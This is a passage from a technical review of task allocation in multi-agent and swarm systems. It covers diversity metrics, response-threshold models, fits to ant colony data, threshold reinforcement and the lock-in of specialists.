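If A and B have one policy, C and D have another, and the two policies are a distance x apart, four of the six pairs differ and SND is 0.67x. With 100 agents split evenly between the two policies, it is about 0.51x. Bettini and colleagues consider this fall useful because it reflects redundancy. In their simulations of agents moving to two shared goals, SND fell from 1.49 with two agents to 0.81 with eight, while hierarchic social entropy, an older measure that groups similar agents before calculating entropy, rose from 1.49 to 1.91. When every agent had its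 own goal, SND stayed close to 1.5 as the team grew from two to eight, while hierarchic social entropy rose from 1.51 to 5.21. Hierarchic social entropy is therefore the better choice for judging how many kinds of behaviour a team has.

SND can reveal differences between agents that reward doesn't. Bettini and colleagues trained two robots to carry an unevenly loaded bar through a gap. Robots with separate policies and robots with a shared one both earned the maximum reward, but the separate policies differed considerably and performed better when the researchers added noise to the robots' observations.

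However, agents can have different policies without dividing the labour, since two agents can do the same job in different styles. Conversely, agents that share the policy "work on the nearest task" will specialise perfectly if they start beside different tasks, but their SND is zero because they would act alike in the same place. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) measures policy differences separately from differences in what agents observe, how the environment affects them, how they affect it and what reward they pursue. This helps a designer find out why agents behave differently.

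Comparing every pair of agents becomes slow in a large team, since 100 agents make 4,950 pairs and 500 make 124,750. Ray (2026) found in *Graph-SND* that a score computed from a random tenth of the pairs tracked the full score throughout the training of 100 agents. With 500 agents, sampling cut the calculation time from 15.5 seconds to 1.6 seconds.

For language-model agents, it may be easier to test whether a numerical feature of behaviour differs consistently between agents. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asked groups of ten agents to guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target, telling them only whether the total was too high or too low. He then checked whether a statistical model fitted the guesses better if it allowed each agent its own usual level or trend. Lasting differences were more common when agents had personas, and more common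 still when they were also told to think about what others might do. The groups' overall success rates did not differ significantly, so here too specialisation had to be measured separately from performance.

### Whether the work gets done

Four figures describe most of what matters about an allocation: the deficit, the overshoot (the number of agents working on a task beyond its demand), the switches per agent (how often agents change tasks), and the share of agents that are idle.

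Deficit and overshoot need separate averages. If a task needs 33 agents and gets 23 and 43 on alternate steps, its average workforce is right, but its average deficit and average overshoot are both 5. Adding tasks together can hide shortages in the same way, because ten surplus cleaners cancel out ten missing foragers in the total without making up for them in practice.

*Swarm Algorithms for Dynamic Task Allocation in Unknown Environments* (2024) reports the total unmet demand, averaged over time, and the average time tasks take to complete per unit of demand. The second average includes only completed tasks, so a swarm that never reaches distant jobs could look fast. When demand changes suddenly, it is also informative to measure how long agents take to reallocate themselves, which is the performance measure Radeva and colleagues use.

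Counts of task switches and idle agents should be compared with a baseline. *Lower Bounds for Dynamic Distributed Task Allocation* (2020) examines whether agents that know every demand can keep the number of switches low. If 100 agents are all busy and demand shifts from a 60:40 split between two tasks to 50:50, at least ten must switch, or 0.1 per agent, and any switches beyond that are unnecessary. A population with 1.5 times the agents it needs should have a third of them idle. If half are idle, some work is probably not getting done.

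### Three meanings of convergence

Researchers may say that a population has converged when it meets demand, when its agents stop switching tasks, or when their thresholds or policies stop changing. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

Thresholds never changed in either population. The population of 100 agents with a threshold of 5 for both tasks met demand, but its agents kept switching indefinitely. The rigid foragers and cleaners never switched, but foraging stayed 17 agents short.

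Thresholds can also keep changing after visible behaviour has settled. Suppose specialists are meeting demand and none changes task, but a rule keeps raising each cleaner's foraging threshold because the cleaner never forages. In the earlier example, cleaners began to help nearly 40 steps after 30 foragers disappeared. If their foraging threshold had drifted from 20 to 30, they would have taken about 63 steps. Deficit, switching and mutual information would have been the same before the loss with or without the drift, so the designer has to log the thresholds to detect it. For learned policies, the designer can compare each agent's policy with an earlier copy on the same observations. A steady SND does not show that the policies have stopped changing, because they can all change while the distances between them stay the same.

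## Setting fixed response thresholds

Fixed thresholds are the simplest of the six mechanisms to build. An agent senses the stimulus for each task and compares it with a number that never changes, so it needs no memory, messages or training. The designer must choose these thresholds, and a poor choice can make the whole population start and stop work at the same time.

### The standard model

Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg published the standard version in 1996. An idle agent with threshold θ takes up a task with stimulus s with probability

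T(s) = sⁿ / (sⁿ + θⁿ)

A working agent stops with a fixed probability p in each step, whatever the stimulus, so a spell of work lasts 1/p steps on average. Meanwhile the stimulus follows the rule

s(t+1) = s(t) + δ − α × (share of agents working)

where δ is the growth of the stimulus per step and α is the amount it would fall in one step if every agent worked. Using the share of agents, and not their number, builds in the assumption that a colony twice as large has twice as much work to do. The stimulus stays level when the share working is δ/α.

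The exponent n determines how sharply agents respond. When the stimulus equals the threshold, the probability of responding is 0.5 whatever the value of n. With n = 2, it is 0.2 at half the threshold and 0.8 at twice the threshold. With n = 10, the figures are 0.001 and 0.999, so the threshold acts almost like a switch. Moen notes that modellers often choose n = 2 because it lets them solve many cases by hand. The exact value may not matter much. Liang and Cai (2026), in *A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers*, used the formula with n = 2 to share out effort in a search algorithm, and the results changed little when they substituted lower exponents they had calculated for human labour markets.

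In this model, the stimulus can settle well below the agents' threshold. Suppose all the agents have the same threshold, a third of them need to be working, and p is 0.2, so a spell of work lasts five steps on average. Idle agents outnumber working ones two to one, so each needs to start with a probability of only 0.1 per step to replace those who stop. With n = 2, the starting probability is 0.1 when the stimulus is a third of the threshold. A designer who wants to hold the stimulus near 10 would therefore set thresholds near 30.

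Moen also gives another formula, T(s) = 1 − e^(−s/θ), which suits agents that cannot measure the stimulus directly. If a robot responds to each piece of litter it meets with probability q, the chance that it has responded at least once after N pieces is 1 − (1 − q)^N. This is the same formula with s = N and θ = −1/ln(1 − q). If q = 0.1, the robot has a threshold of about 9.5 pieces, even though it does not count them.

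### The match with Wilson's ants

The first test of the model was Wilson's 1984 work on *Pheidole*. Colonies normally have between 3 and 20 minors for each major, depending on the species. In three species, Wilson changed the ratio so that majors outnumbered minors. The majors then performed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many kinds of act, and their rate of activity rose 15- to 30-fold. The change took less than an hour, and it reversed about as quickly when he restored the minors.

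According to Moen, the model fits Wilson's data well when majors have a threshold of 8, minors have a threshold of 1, α is 3, δ is 1 and p is 0.2. With those values and n = 2, majors spend about 1% of their time on the task when they make up a tenth of the colony, 4% when they make up half and 22% when they make up four fifths. The sharp rise starts when about 60% of the colony are majors. The task needs a third of the colony's time, and beyond that point the minors cannot supply it all, because each rests for a step between spells of work and so can work at most five steps in six.

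Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg, in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, describe the agreement with Wilson's results as excellent, but they chose the model's values to fit the data. The predicted curve depends on three adjustable quantities: δ/α, p and the ratio of the two thresholds. A smooth rising curve is not hard to fit with three, so the match is only weak evidence that the ants use fixed thresholds. The fitted values also don't describe the whole genus, since majors of *Pheidole pallidula* work at a steady rate whatever the ratio of minors to majors.

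### Random responses and sharp cut-offs

A designer can replace the probability with the sharp cut-off from the earlier example, a deterministic rule under which agents also stop as soon as the stimulus falls below their threshold. Agents following this rule need different thresholds to avoid all acting at once, whereas random responses stagger even identical agents.

Wu, Mathias and colleagues point out in *Effects of Response Threshold Distribution on Dynamic Division of Labor* (2020) that randomness alone does not produce specialists or reduce switching, because every agent is equally likely to respond. When agents have different thresholds, the most sensitive ones respond first and are the most likely to stay on the task.

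Randomness also makes the response less precise. If 100 identical agents each work 30% of the time, independently, the number working will typically differ from 30 by four or five even when the stimulus is constant. The quitting rule adds a delay. If the need disappears and p is 0.2, about a third of the agents that were working will still be working five steps later. This persistence is wasteful here, but it can help when switching tasks takes a lot of time or energy, since it keeps agents from leaving a task whenever the stimulus dips.

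### How far apart to set the thresholds

The deterministic rule makes it easy to see what the spread of thresholds does. Suppose 100 agents have thresholds spread evenly between 0 and R. When the stimulus is s, a share s/R of them works, so the stimulus at the next step is

s′ = s + δ − αs/R

The stimulus settles at s = Rδ/α. If R = 100, δ = 3 and α = 10, it settles at 30, with 30 agents working. These are always the 30 agents with the lowest thresholds, so no agent switches.

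If all 100 agents instead have a threshold of 50, the stimulus climbs from zero to 51, and then they all work at once and bring it down to 44. The population settles into a ten-step cycle in which all 100 agents work in three steps and none work in the other seven. An average of 30 agents still work per step, but no step has the right number. The average deficit is 21 agents, the average overshoot is also 21, and each agent starts or stops work six times per cycle.

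The average threshold is not enough to specify a population, because identical and evenly spread thresholds can have the same average. Frank (1999), in *Development of colony phenotype in social insects controlled by frequency-dependent thresholds*, showed that variation around a given average changes how many workers take up a behaviour. For example, a stimulus of 30 gets 30 of 100 agents working if their thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100, but none if every threshold is 50.

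The range R also determines how the population recovers from a disturbance. Subtracting the settling level from both sides of the equation gives

new gap = (1 − α/R) × old gap

where the gap is the distance of the stimulus from its settling level. If α is greater than R, the multiplier is negative, so the stimulus overshoots and approaches from the other side. If α is greater than 2R, the multiplier is below −1 and each overshoot is larger than the last. With δ = 3 and α = 10, the results are:

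| Range R | Stimulus settles at | Gap multiplier | Steps to close 90% of a gap | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 0.9 | 22 | Slow and smooth |
| 20 | 6 | 0.5 | 4 | Fast and smooth |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Immediate |
| 8 | 2.4 | −0.25 | 2 | Overshoots, then settles |
| 5 | 1.5 | −1 | Never | Keeps cycling |
| 4 | 1.2 | −1.5 | Never | Swings between 0 and 75 agents |

A narrow range therefore makes the system faster but less stable. It also keeps the stimulus lower, so less work is neglected at any time. In the last row, the swings stop growing only because the stimulus cannot go below zero. The 75 agents could remove 7.5 units of stimulus, but only 6 are present, so a fifth of their effort is wasted.

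Setting R equal to α leaves little room for error, even though it looks ideal. If agents act on a reading that is one step old, overshooting in this example begins when R falls below 40 instead of 10, and the population becomes unstable below 10 instead of 5. A designer who doesn't know α or the delay precisely should choose a wider range and accept a slower response.

If the thresholds are not evenly spread, the number near the settling level matters most, because agents with those thresholds start or stop when the stimulus changes slightly. A cluster there has the same effect as a narrow range. *Ants in a Labyrinth* describes an extreme case in which half of a colony has one low threshold and the other half one high threshold. With a sharp cut-off, the colony can respond only with none, half or all of its ants.

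Small errors in sensing can prevent such lockstep, as they did among the foragers with identical thresholds in the first example. Fontanari, de Oliveira and Campos (2023), in *Evolving division of labor in a response threshold model*, calculated how much error is needed when all the agents have identical thresholds for two tasks. For demand like that in the example, their formula gives a minimum standard deviation of about 0.11α. Duarte and colleagues had used about three times as much. With less error than the minimum, the stimulus alternates between two levels. As the error shrinks further, the cycle can double in length repeatedly and eventually become irregular. The average amount of work stayed the same throughout, so the problem would not show up in a log of average output.

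### Making the groups large enough

Different thresholds do not guarantee specialists. In one of Fontanari and colleagues' examples, 25 of 100 agents were quick to take up the first task and the other 75 were quick to take up the second. The division of labour was perfect for the first 100 steps. But each task needed about 33 agents, so the stimulus for the first task kept rising until it reached the thresholds of the larger group. From then on, about eight of the 75 had to work on the first task at any time, and because all 75 had the same thresholds, they took turns. The division could last when the agents were split into two groups of 50.

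Specialists therefore last only if each group is at least as large as the demand for its task. The recruits from the larger group were still useful, because without them the first task would have had a permanent deficit. Whether to prevent such recruitment depends on how much is lost when an agent switches tasks.

Specialisation disappears when there is too much work. If each of two equally demanding tasks needs more than half the agents, both stimuli rise without limit and eventually pass every threshold. Every agent will then do either task, so agents choose at random and switch half the time. Fontanari and colleagues did not penalise switching. If switching takes time, agents get less done when there are already too few of them, and the backlog grows faster.

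### Comparing distributions in a moving-target test

Wu and colleagues compared four ways of setting thresholds in a simulation where 200 agents jointly steered a tracker after a moving target. The four tasks were to push the tracker north, east, south or west, and an agent could also stay idle. The stimulus for pushing east, for example, was how far east of the tracker the target was. In each step, the target moved 3 units and the tracker up to 9, depending on the share of agents that pushed.

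The agents had identical thresholds or drew them from a uniform, a Gaussian or a Poisson distribution. A uniform distribution makes every value in the range equally likely, a Gaussian distribution is bell-shaped, and the Poisson distribution in this test led many agents to respond at low stimulus levels. The target followed ten paths, including smooth curves, zigzags and two random routes. Each combination had 20 runs of 500 steps.

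Uniform thresholds kept the tracker significantly closer to the target than any other setting. Gaussian thresholds came second overall, with almost as few task switches. Agents with Poisson thresholds switched about twice as often and overreacted to small errors, so the tracker travelled farther than the target. Identical thresholds were the worst on every measure, with agents averaging more than 400 switches in a 500-step run.

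The equation for evenly spread thresholds helps to explain why the uniform setting did so well. All 200 agents responded when the target was 10 units away, so on a straight path east, uniform thresholds give s′ = s + 3 − 9s/10, the earlier equation with δ = 3, α = 9 and R = 10. The gap multiplier is 0.1, so the tracker corrects 90% of an error in one step without overshooting, which is close to the best possible. A distribution with more thresholds near the working level would tend to overshoot at the same range, but might do well at a wider one.

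Wu and colleagues conclude that a uniform distribution is best for artificial swarms. Their results make it a sensible default, but the researchers tested only one range of thresholds, and every agent could sense the whole error. Identical thresholds performed much worse, and this result is easier to generalise because it follows from all the agents receiving the same signal and applying the same cut-off.

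Swarms with uniform or Gaussian thresholds followed smoothly curving paths more accurately than zigzags, but they usually switched tasks less on zigzags. Once enough agents are pushing in the right directions along a straight section of a zigzag, none has to switch tasks until the next corner. Demand that changes abruptly but rarely may therefore lead to larger errors and fewer switches than demand that changes gently and constantly.

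In experiments with up to twelve robots in 2000, Krieger and Billeter gave the robots different thresholds for going out to forage, with the level of a shared food store as the stimulus. Because the robots all responded to the same store, identical thresholds would have sent them out together. Wu and colleagues cite these experiments among the evidence that variation makes the division of labour more stable and effective. With only twelve robots, even well-spaced thresholds give a coarse response. If the store needs 30% of the robots, or 3.6 of them, three can forage all the time while a fourth goes in and out. A larger swarm can match demand more closely, and a smaller proportion of its robots has to keep switching.

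### When two tasks compete for the same agent

Tasks also compete for agents, and a simple threshold rule can handle this badly. In *Neural Networks as Mechanisms to Regulate Division of Labor*, Lichocki, Tarapore and colleagues (2012) simulated colonies of 1,000 workers with two tasks. One was to collect as much food as possible, and the other was to keep the stock of a second item between 140 and 160. Food counted towards the colony's score only while the stock was within those limits, so the colony had to move workers between tasks quickly and in the right numbers.

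The researchers compared three rules, using simulated evolution to find good settings for each. Under the deterministic rule, a worker did the task for which the stimulus exceeded its threshold by the most. Under the probabilistic rule, that excess was the worker's probability of doing the task. The third rule was also deterministic, but before subtracting the threshold, it multiplied each stimulus by a weight that could differ between workers.

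The deterministic rule has a hidden restriction. A worker prefers foraging to regulating the stock when

s(forage) − s(regulate) > θ(forage) − θ(regulate)

The right-hand side never changes, so a worker can go from regulating to foraging only if the foraging stimulus rises relative to the regulating stimulus. But in this simulation the foraging stimulus fell as the food store filled, so workers that had finished regulating the stock often became idle even though more food would have been useful. Changing the thresholds moves the point at which a worker switches, but switching still depends on the difference between the two stimuli.

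A worker that gives the foraging stimulus a weight of zero doesn't respond to it. If its foraging threshold is also slightly below zero, which the simulation allowed, the worker forages by default, however full the store is. It changes task only when the need to regulate the stock becomes strong enough.

Colonies with the deterministic rule scored 20.4% lower than those with weights, and colonies with the probabilistic rule scored 10.3% lower than those with weights. The probabilistic rule let workers change tasks more freely, but it was imprecise. Colonies with this rule switched between foraging, regulating and being idle about 10,900 times in 100 steps, compared with about 4,500 times for colonies with weights and 3,800 for those with the deterministic rule.

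These margins probably exaggerate the difference for most applications. The score dropped to zero as soon as the stock left a narrow band, which heavily penalised small errors. Switching tasks carried no penalty, which favoured the probabilistic rule. Lichocki and colleagues also expected all three rules to do well when there are two foraging tasks and no need to move workers between them.

They also found a simpler repair. When workers encountered the tasks in random order and took the first one whose stimulus exceeded their threshold, colonies performed about as well as those with weights. A designer can keep plain thresholds and randomise the order in which agents check tasks. This makes individual agents somewhat less predictable, but avoids two extra settings per agent.

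### What thresholds failed to explain in ants

The strictest biological test of the fixed-threshold model used the clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi*. Its workers reproduce without mating and all at the same time, so experimenters can assemble colonies from ants of known genotype, age and body type. Ulrich and colleagues filmed 120 colonies of 8 or 16 workers, some with one type of ant and others with equal numbers of two types. They recorded how widely each ant ranged, because foragers go farther from the nest than ants that nurse larvae.

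They first simulated colonies in which the two types differed only in their average threshold. The simulations made three predictions. Mixed colonies should have a stronger division of labour, because their thresholds are more varied. All colonies should have the same average behaviour, because demand determines the total amount of work. And the two types should behave more differently when mixed, because the more sensitive type leaves less for the other to do. The results depended on how the ants differed:

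| Prediction | Two genotypes | Young and old ants | Two body types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed colonies divide labour more | Not consistently | Yes | Yes |
| Average behaviour is the same in colonies of either type | No | No | No significant difference |
| Mixing makes the types less alike | No, they became more alike | No detectable effect | Yes |

Only the body types behaved broadly as predicted. The most surprising mismatch with the predictions was that the genotypes converged, since thresholds alone should push them apart. Ulrich and colleagues could reproduce this convergence by also letting ants differ in efficiency, meaning how much one ant's work reduces the stimulus.

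In one simulation, the stimulus for each task grew by 0.6 per step. If every ant worked on a task, their work reduced its stimulus by 4.5 per step for an efficient type of ant and by 2 for an inefficient type. In a colony of their own, efficient ants need to spend about 13% of their time on the task, and inefficient ants need to spend 30%. If the two types have equal thresholds and share a colony, both spend about 18% of their time on it. The efficient ants work more than they did in their own colony because they make up for the others, although no ant has copied another or changed its threshold.

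Differences in efficiency therefore make the types more alike when they mix, while differences in threshold make them less alike. The balance between the two effects could produce all three patterns. The researchers also varied the demand from the larvae. When demand was too high for the inefficient type to meet alone, mixing changed one type's behaviour more than the other's, as in one of the genotype experiments.

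The expanded model remains a candidate explanation, because it has more settings to adjust and the researchers did not measure the ants' thresholds or efficiencies directly. The evidence against the simpler model is stronger, because its failures don't depend on particular values. For an engineer, the time an agent spends on a task is a poor guide to its threshold. If a fleet mixes old and new robots and the new ones suddenly work more, their thresholds may be fine, and they may be compensating for slower partners. Lowering the old robots' thresholds would then shift work to the least efficient agents.

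### Stimuli that differ from place to place

Most of these models assume that every agent senses the same stimulus, which is unrealistic when the stimulus comes from larvae scattered around a nest. In *Ants in a Labyrinth*, 20 simulated ants tended 500 larvae spaced around a ring. An ant could sense only the larva beneath it and the two on either side, and ants could not pass one another. The ants' thresholds were evenly distributed, and the larvae were all alike.

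The ants eventually formed five clusters. Those with high thresholds stayed in the clusters, while those with low thresholds moved between them and did most of the work. The low-threshold ants kept the others confined by dealing with nearby larvae before the need became strong enough to attract them. In a two-dimensional version, small differences in threshold could also lead to large differences in work. A designer who has tested thresholds with a shared signal can therefore expect a more uneven workload when agents sense only their surroundings, and should check that the most sensitive agents do not wear out or run down their batteries.

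Using fixed thresholds also means assuming that agents stay the same. Theraulaz and colleagues consider their earlier model valid only over periods short enough for this to be roughly true, and cite honeybee experiments in which age or learning affected the tasks that workers did. A robot's gripper wears out, and a worker may improve with practice, but a threshold fixed at the start does not change to reflect either.

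## Letting experience change the thresholds

In threshold reinforcement, an agent's threshold for a task falls while it performs that task and rises while it doesn't, so agents that start out identical can become specialists. The same feedback can stop those specialists from switching roles when demand changes.

### The rule and its tipping point

Biologists had suggested this kind of feedback by the 1980s, but in 1998 Theraulaz and colleagues worked out what it does when several tasks compete for the same agents. They kept the standard response formula with an exponent of 2, and over each short period Δt they changed an agent's threshold θ for a task as follows:

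θ → θ − ξΔt if the agent performs the task

θ → θ + φΔt if it does not

The learning rate is ξ, the forgetting rate is φ, and every threshold stays between 1 and 1,000. "Learning" here means that an agent becomes readier to start a task, without getting better at it.

If an agent spends a share x of its time on a task, its threshold changes on average by (1 − x)φ − xξ per unit of time. The two terms balance when

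x = φ / (φ + ξ)

With ξ = 10 and φ = 1, an agent's threshold stays constant when x, the share of its time spent on the task, is 1/11, or about 9%. An agent that spends 20% of its time on the task lowers its threshold by 1.2 per time unit, and one that spends 5% raises it by 0.45. A lower threshold leads to more work, which lowers the threshold further, and the reverse happens when the threshold rises, so agents move away from 9% in both directions.

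The tipping point can also be written as a threshold. An agent with only one task settles into working a fraction x = T / (T + p) of the time, where T is its probability of starting and p its probability of stopping. If p is 0.2, x is 1/11 when T is 0.02, which happens when the agent's threshold is seven times the stimulus. With the stimulus steady at 20, the tipping point is therefore a threshold of 140, so an agent with a threshold of 130 drifts towards the minimum and one with a threshold of 150 drifts towards the maximum.

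Time spent on other tasks lowers this dividing line. An agent that already spends 80% of its time on a second task needs a starting probability of about 0.17 to keep spending more than 9% of its time on the first, which requires a threshold below about 45. An agent with a threshold of 130 would specialise in the first task if it were otherwise free, but here it drifts away from that task. Specialising in one task therefore makes an agent less likely to specialise in another, although the rule updates each threshold separately.

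### How identical agents come to differ

In their first simulation, Theraulaz and colleagues gave five agents a threshold of 500 for each of two tasks. Each task needed a third of the group's time, or the work of about 1.7 agents. The agents started out identical and would have stayed so without small random disturbances in how much each one worked, which represented slightly different local conditions.

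Small differences become important because the rule subtracts a fixed amount rather than a percentage. Suppose chance has left two agents with thresholds of 500 and 520. At a stimulus of 500, they start work with probabilities of 50% and 48%. If both thresholds then fall by 480, to 20 and 40, and the stimulus falls to 20, the probabilities become 50% and 20%. The first agent now does most of the work and keeps the stimulus low. Once the second agent spends less than 9% of its time on the task, its threshold starts to rise.

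Three of the five agents became specialists in task 1 and two in task 2. The task 1 specialists spent about 55% of their time on their own task, and the task 2 specialists about 80%. All five spent about 5% on the other task, which is below the tipping point, so the pattern maintains itself. The uneven split also left task 2 with little spare capacity, because an agent can work at most 83% of the time when p is 0.2, and both task 2 specialists were already close to that limit.

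When the agents started with random thresholds, those with a low initial threshold for a task were more likely to specialise in it. One of the five agents ended up with low thresholds for both tasks. Theraulaz and colleagues count it as a specialist in each, although someone reading a log of its behaviour might call it a generalist.

### Choosing how fast agents forget

The researchers then varied the forgetting rate, φ, in a population of 100 agents, keeping φ + ξ at 11. They counted an agent as a specialist in a task if its threshold ended up below 100. All the agents became specialists when φ was below 0.4. Between 0.4 and 2, the number of specialists fell as φ rose, and above 2 there were none. Populations with φ just below 0.4 took a long time to settle, because the many sensitive agents kept the stimulus so low that each seldom started work.

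The tipping point doesn't predict the upper limit. At φ = 2 the tipping point is still only 18%, while agents have to average 33% of their time on each task to meet demand. A designer therefore has to simulate the population with its own demands and rates.

Specialisation also depends on how long a spell of work lasts. With ξ = 10 and φ = 1, all the agents specialised when p was below 0.04, so that an average spell lasted more than 25 time units. The number of specialists dropped sharply just above 0.04, then rose until all the agents specialised again above 0.42. At that point an agent can work only about 70% of the time, and the two tasks together need 67% of everyone's time, so almost every agent has to respond readily.

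The rule does not depend on whether specialists get more done, so it will produce them even where the break-even calculation favours generalists. *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems* cites a threshold-based model without this weakness. In that model, a swarm learned either to remain generalist or to partition the task, depending on how inefficient the generalist strategy was.

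### Removing the specialists and bringing them back

Threshold reinforcement predicts that replacement specialists are more likely to keep their role the longer the original specialists are away, which biologists can test. Theraulaz and colleagues simulated 100 agents that had split evenly between two tasks, removed the 50 specialists in task 1, and returned them after a delay. If the delay was short, the remaining agents had no time to change. After about 1,700 time units, some of them had become specialists in task 1, but they gave up the role when the original specialists came back. If the absence lasted more than about 3,700 units, the replacements tended to keep the role, because their thresholds for the task had fallen and those of the returning agents had risen.

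Those times depend on the model's rates and its threshold range of 1 to 1,000, so they can't be converted into days for an ant colony. The useful prediction is that there are two critical delays, one before replacements appear and a longer one after which they become permanent. Fixed thresholds can explain only the first.

An experiment on the wasp *Polistes instabilis* found a lag between removing water foragers and replacements appearing. Theraulaz and colleagues point out that this lag fits both fixed and changing thresholds, and that only a second critical delay would show that thresholds change. They also suggest a way to separate experience from ageing. If young workers normally do a task, an experimenter could remove them until older workers take over, then see whether the older workers keep doing it, which ageing alone would not make them do.

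The earlier studies that Theraulaz and colleagues cite provide only indirect evidence that experience changes thresholds. Honeybees that had foraged for longer were less likely to return to nursing, and bees that researchers had forced to forage early had brains organised like those of normal, older foragers. Both results suggest that doing a task changes the worker, but neither study measured thresholds before and after the task.

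### Why specialists get stuck

Designers usually care less about returning specialists than about changed demand. Kazakova and Wu (2018), in *Specialization versus Re-Specialization*, tested 20 agents on four tasks, with thresholds and stimuli that both ran from 0 to 1. Each time an agent worked on a task, its threshold for that task fell by 0.01 and its other three thresholds rose by a third as much. An agent's threshold for a task therefore fell overall only if that task took up more than 25% of its work, and an agent that divided its work evenly among the four tasks was exactly at this tipping point.

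A simulated day had 10 steps, and demand changed every 50 days. The researchers presented three sets of demands to agents with fresh random thresholds, then to already fully specialised agents that carried their thresholds from one set to the next. The table gives averages over 32 runs and the minimum number of agents that would have had to change task if the previous allocation had matched demand.

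| Demand for the four tasks, % of all work | Agents that had to move | Daily switches, fresh agents | Daily switches, specialised agents | Last switch, fresh agents | Last switch, specialised agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 20, 30, 15 | 6 | 3.5 | 34.4 | 34% of the way through | 99.8% |
| 40, 25, 25, 10 | 2 | 3.1 | 13.5 | 35% | 94% |
| 10, 25, 25, 40 | 6 | 2.8 | 25.8 | 31% | 99.8% |

Kazakova and Wu print the switching figures with percent signs but describe them as counts out of 200 possible switches a day. If the figures are percentages, the first row corresponds to about 7 and 69 switches a day. The difference is tenfold either way.

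The extra switching did not improve the allocation. In the third period, work on task 2 missed its target by an average of 15.5% with specialised agents and 1.4% with fresh ones. Some other tasks came slightly closer to their targets with specialised agents, but these gains were much smaller than the loss on task 2.

The response formula causes this. When an agent's threshold θ for its old task is zero, s² / (s² + θ²) equals 1 for any stimulus s above zero, so the agent is certain to do that task if any of it remains undone. When a threshold is 1, the maximum, the probability never exceeds 50%, because the stimulus cannot go above 1 either. Agents considered the task with the highest probability first, so a specialist looked at a completely neglected task only when the stimulus for its old task was exactly zero. Kazakova and Wu set the probability of working to 50% in that case, which gave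 the agent about a 25% chance of taking up the neglected task. As soon as it did, its old task began to fall behind, and the agent returned to it.

A few steps of new work are not enough to break a specialist's habit. After ten steps in a row on the neglected task, for example, its threshold might be 0.9 for that task and 0.033 for the old one. If the old task then has a stimulus of just 0.1 and the neglected one has the maximum of 1, the probabilities are 90% for the old task and 55% for the neglected one, so the agent still considers the old task first.

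Thresholds at these extremes are in a sink state, a setting that is easy to reach and hard to leave. In *Adaptable Decentralized Task Allocation of Swarm Agents*, Kazakova (2019) found milder effects of the same conflict among 1,000 agents patrolling a nested set of areas. The agents distributed themselves in the right proportions, but about 2% task switching continued after the allocation reached equilibrium.

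The 20-agent experiment was a demanding test because the tasks needed exactly 100% of the available work, so any agent on the wrong task caused a deficit somewhere. In the 1998 model, by contrast, the stimulus has no upper limit, so a neglected task could eventually attract specialists in the other task, and did so after about 1,700 time units. Threshold reinforcement therefore doesn't always lead to permanent lock-in. The risk of lock-in is greatest when the stimulus has a ceiling, the lowest threshold is zero and the population has no spare capacity.

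### Resetting the thresholds

The most direct remedy is to make agents forget the thresholds they have learned. Kazakova, Wu and Sukthankar (2020) added forgetting to threshold reinforcement in *Respecializing swarms by forgetting reinforced thresholds* and found that it could improve both efficiency and stability when demand changed. Kazakova describes the method as a reset, in which each agent watches for a change in the stimuli that suggests its specialisation is out of date, then discards its thresholds and specialises again. The agents recognised changes accurately without exchanging messages and made fewer unnecessary switches.

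In the 2018 experiment, the fresh agents received new random thresholds on the day demand changed, which amounts to a perfectly timed reset. The difference between 34.4 and 3.5 daily switches is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much a reset helps when detection is perfect. A real detector will sometimes react late or mistake noise for a change.

Resetting everyone also discards specialisations that are still useful. When demand changed from 35, 20, 30 and 15% to 40, 25, 25 and 10%, only two of the 20 agents needed to move, but a general reset would have erased the specialisations of all 20. Fresh agents made their last switch after about 17 days on average, so if demand changed every 10 days, a population that reset each time might never settle. Kazakova and Wu suggested that resets could be limited to the parts of a system where the stimulus had changed sharply, which would help if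 agents in different places sensed different stimuli.

The reset also depends on a steady stimulus. Kazakova and Sukthankar (2020), in *Adaptable and stable decentralized task allocation for hierarchical domains*, explain why the current deficit is a poor choice. When the right number of agents are working, the deficit is zero, so agents leave and the deficit returns. Their stimulus accumulates instead:

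new stimulus = old stimulus + (1 / steps in a cycle) × (1 − work done / work needed)

With a cycle of 100 steps, complete neglect raises the stimulus by 0.01 per step. If agents do exactly the required work, the stimulus stays constant and gives them no reason to leave. An agent looking for changed demand is then less likely to react to swings the population itself has caused.

Forgetting is a drawback when old demands return, because a population that alternates between two seasonal patterns would have to relearn each one every time. *Lifelong Evolution of Swarms* (Leuzzi, Jones and colleagues, 2025) treats adapting to a changed task without losing earlier knowledge as a key skill. An agent could keep some of its earlier knowledge by storing its thresholds before a reset and restoring them if the earlier pattern of stimuli reappeared, but it would need more memory and a way to recognise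 the pattern.

### Keeping thresholds away from the extremes

A designer can also prevent agents from becoming so specialised that they need a reset. The probability of responding depends only on the ratio of stimulus to threshold. An agent that considers its most probable task first will therefore put a neglected task ahead of its old one only if

(neglected stimulus / old stimulus) > (threshold for neglected task / threshold for old task)

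With thresholds of 1 and 0, no stimulus for the neglected task is high enough while any stimulus for the old task remains. If thresholds can't fall below 0.1, the neglected task needs a stimulus ten times that of the old one. With limits of 0.25 and 0.75, three times is enough. Narrower limits make it easier for agents to change roles but make specialists less responsive to their own tasks. An agent with a threshold of 0.25 responds to a stimulus of 0.25 only half the time, whereas one with a threshold of 0 always responds.

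Agents can have different threshold limits, so that some become strong specialists while others remain easier to move. In *PID-inspired modifications in response threshold models in swarm intelligent systems*, Kebari, Wu and Mathias (2023) tested two versions of this remedy. In one, each agent drew its minimum threshold at random between 0 and 0.5 and its maximum between 0.5 and 1. In the other, it drew two numbers between 0 and 1 and used the smaller as its minimum. Two of the three researchers had proposed individual ranges in 2020 and found the allocation about as good as with a common range, and more stable.

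The 2023 results were less encouraging. The researchers used the same moving-target test as Wu and colleagues, in which agents push a tracker north, east, south or west. Agents with individual ranges changed roles early in a run but responded less and less later. Each agent could still get stuck at its own limits. The second version can also give an agent a range as narrow as 0.50 to 0.52, which makes its threshold almost fixed.

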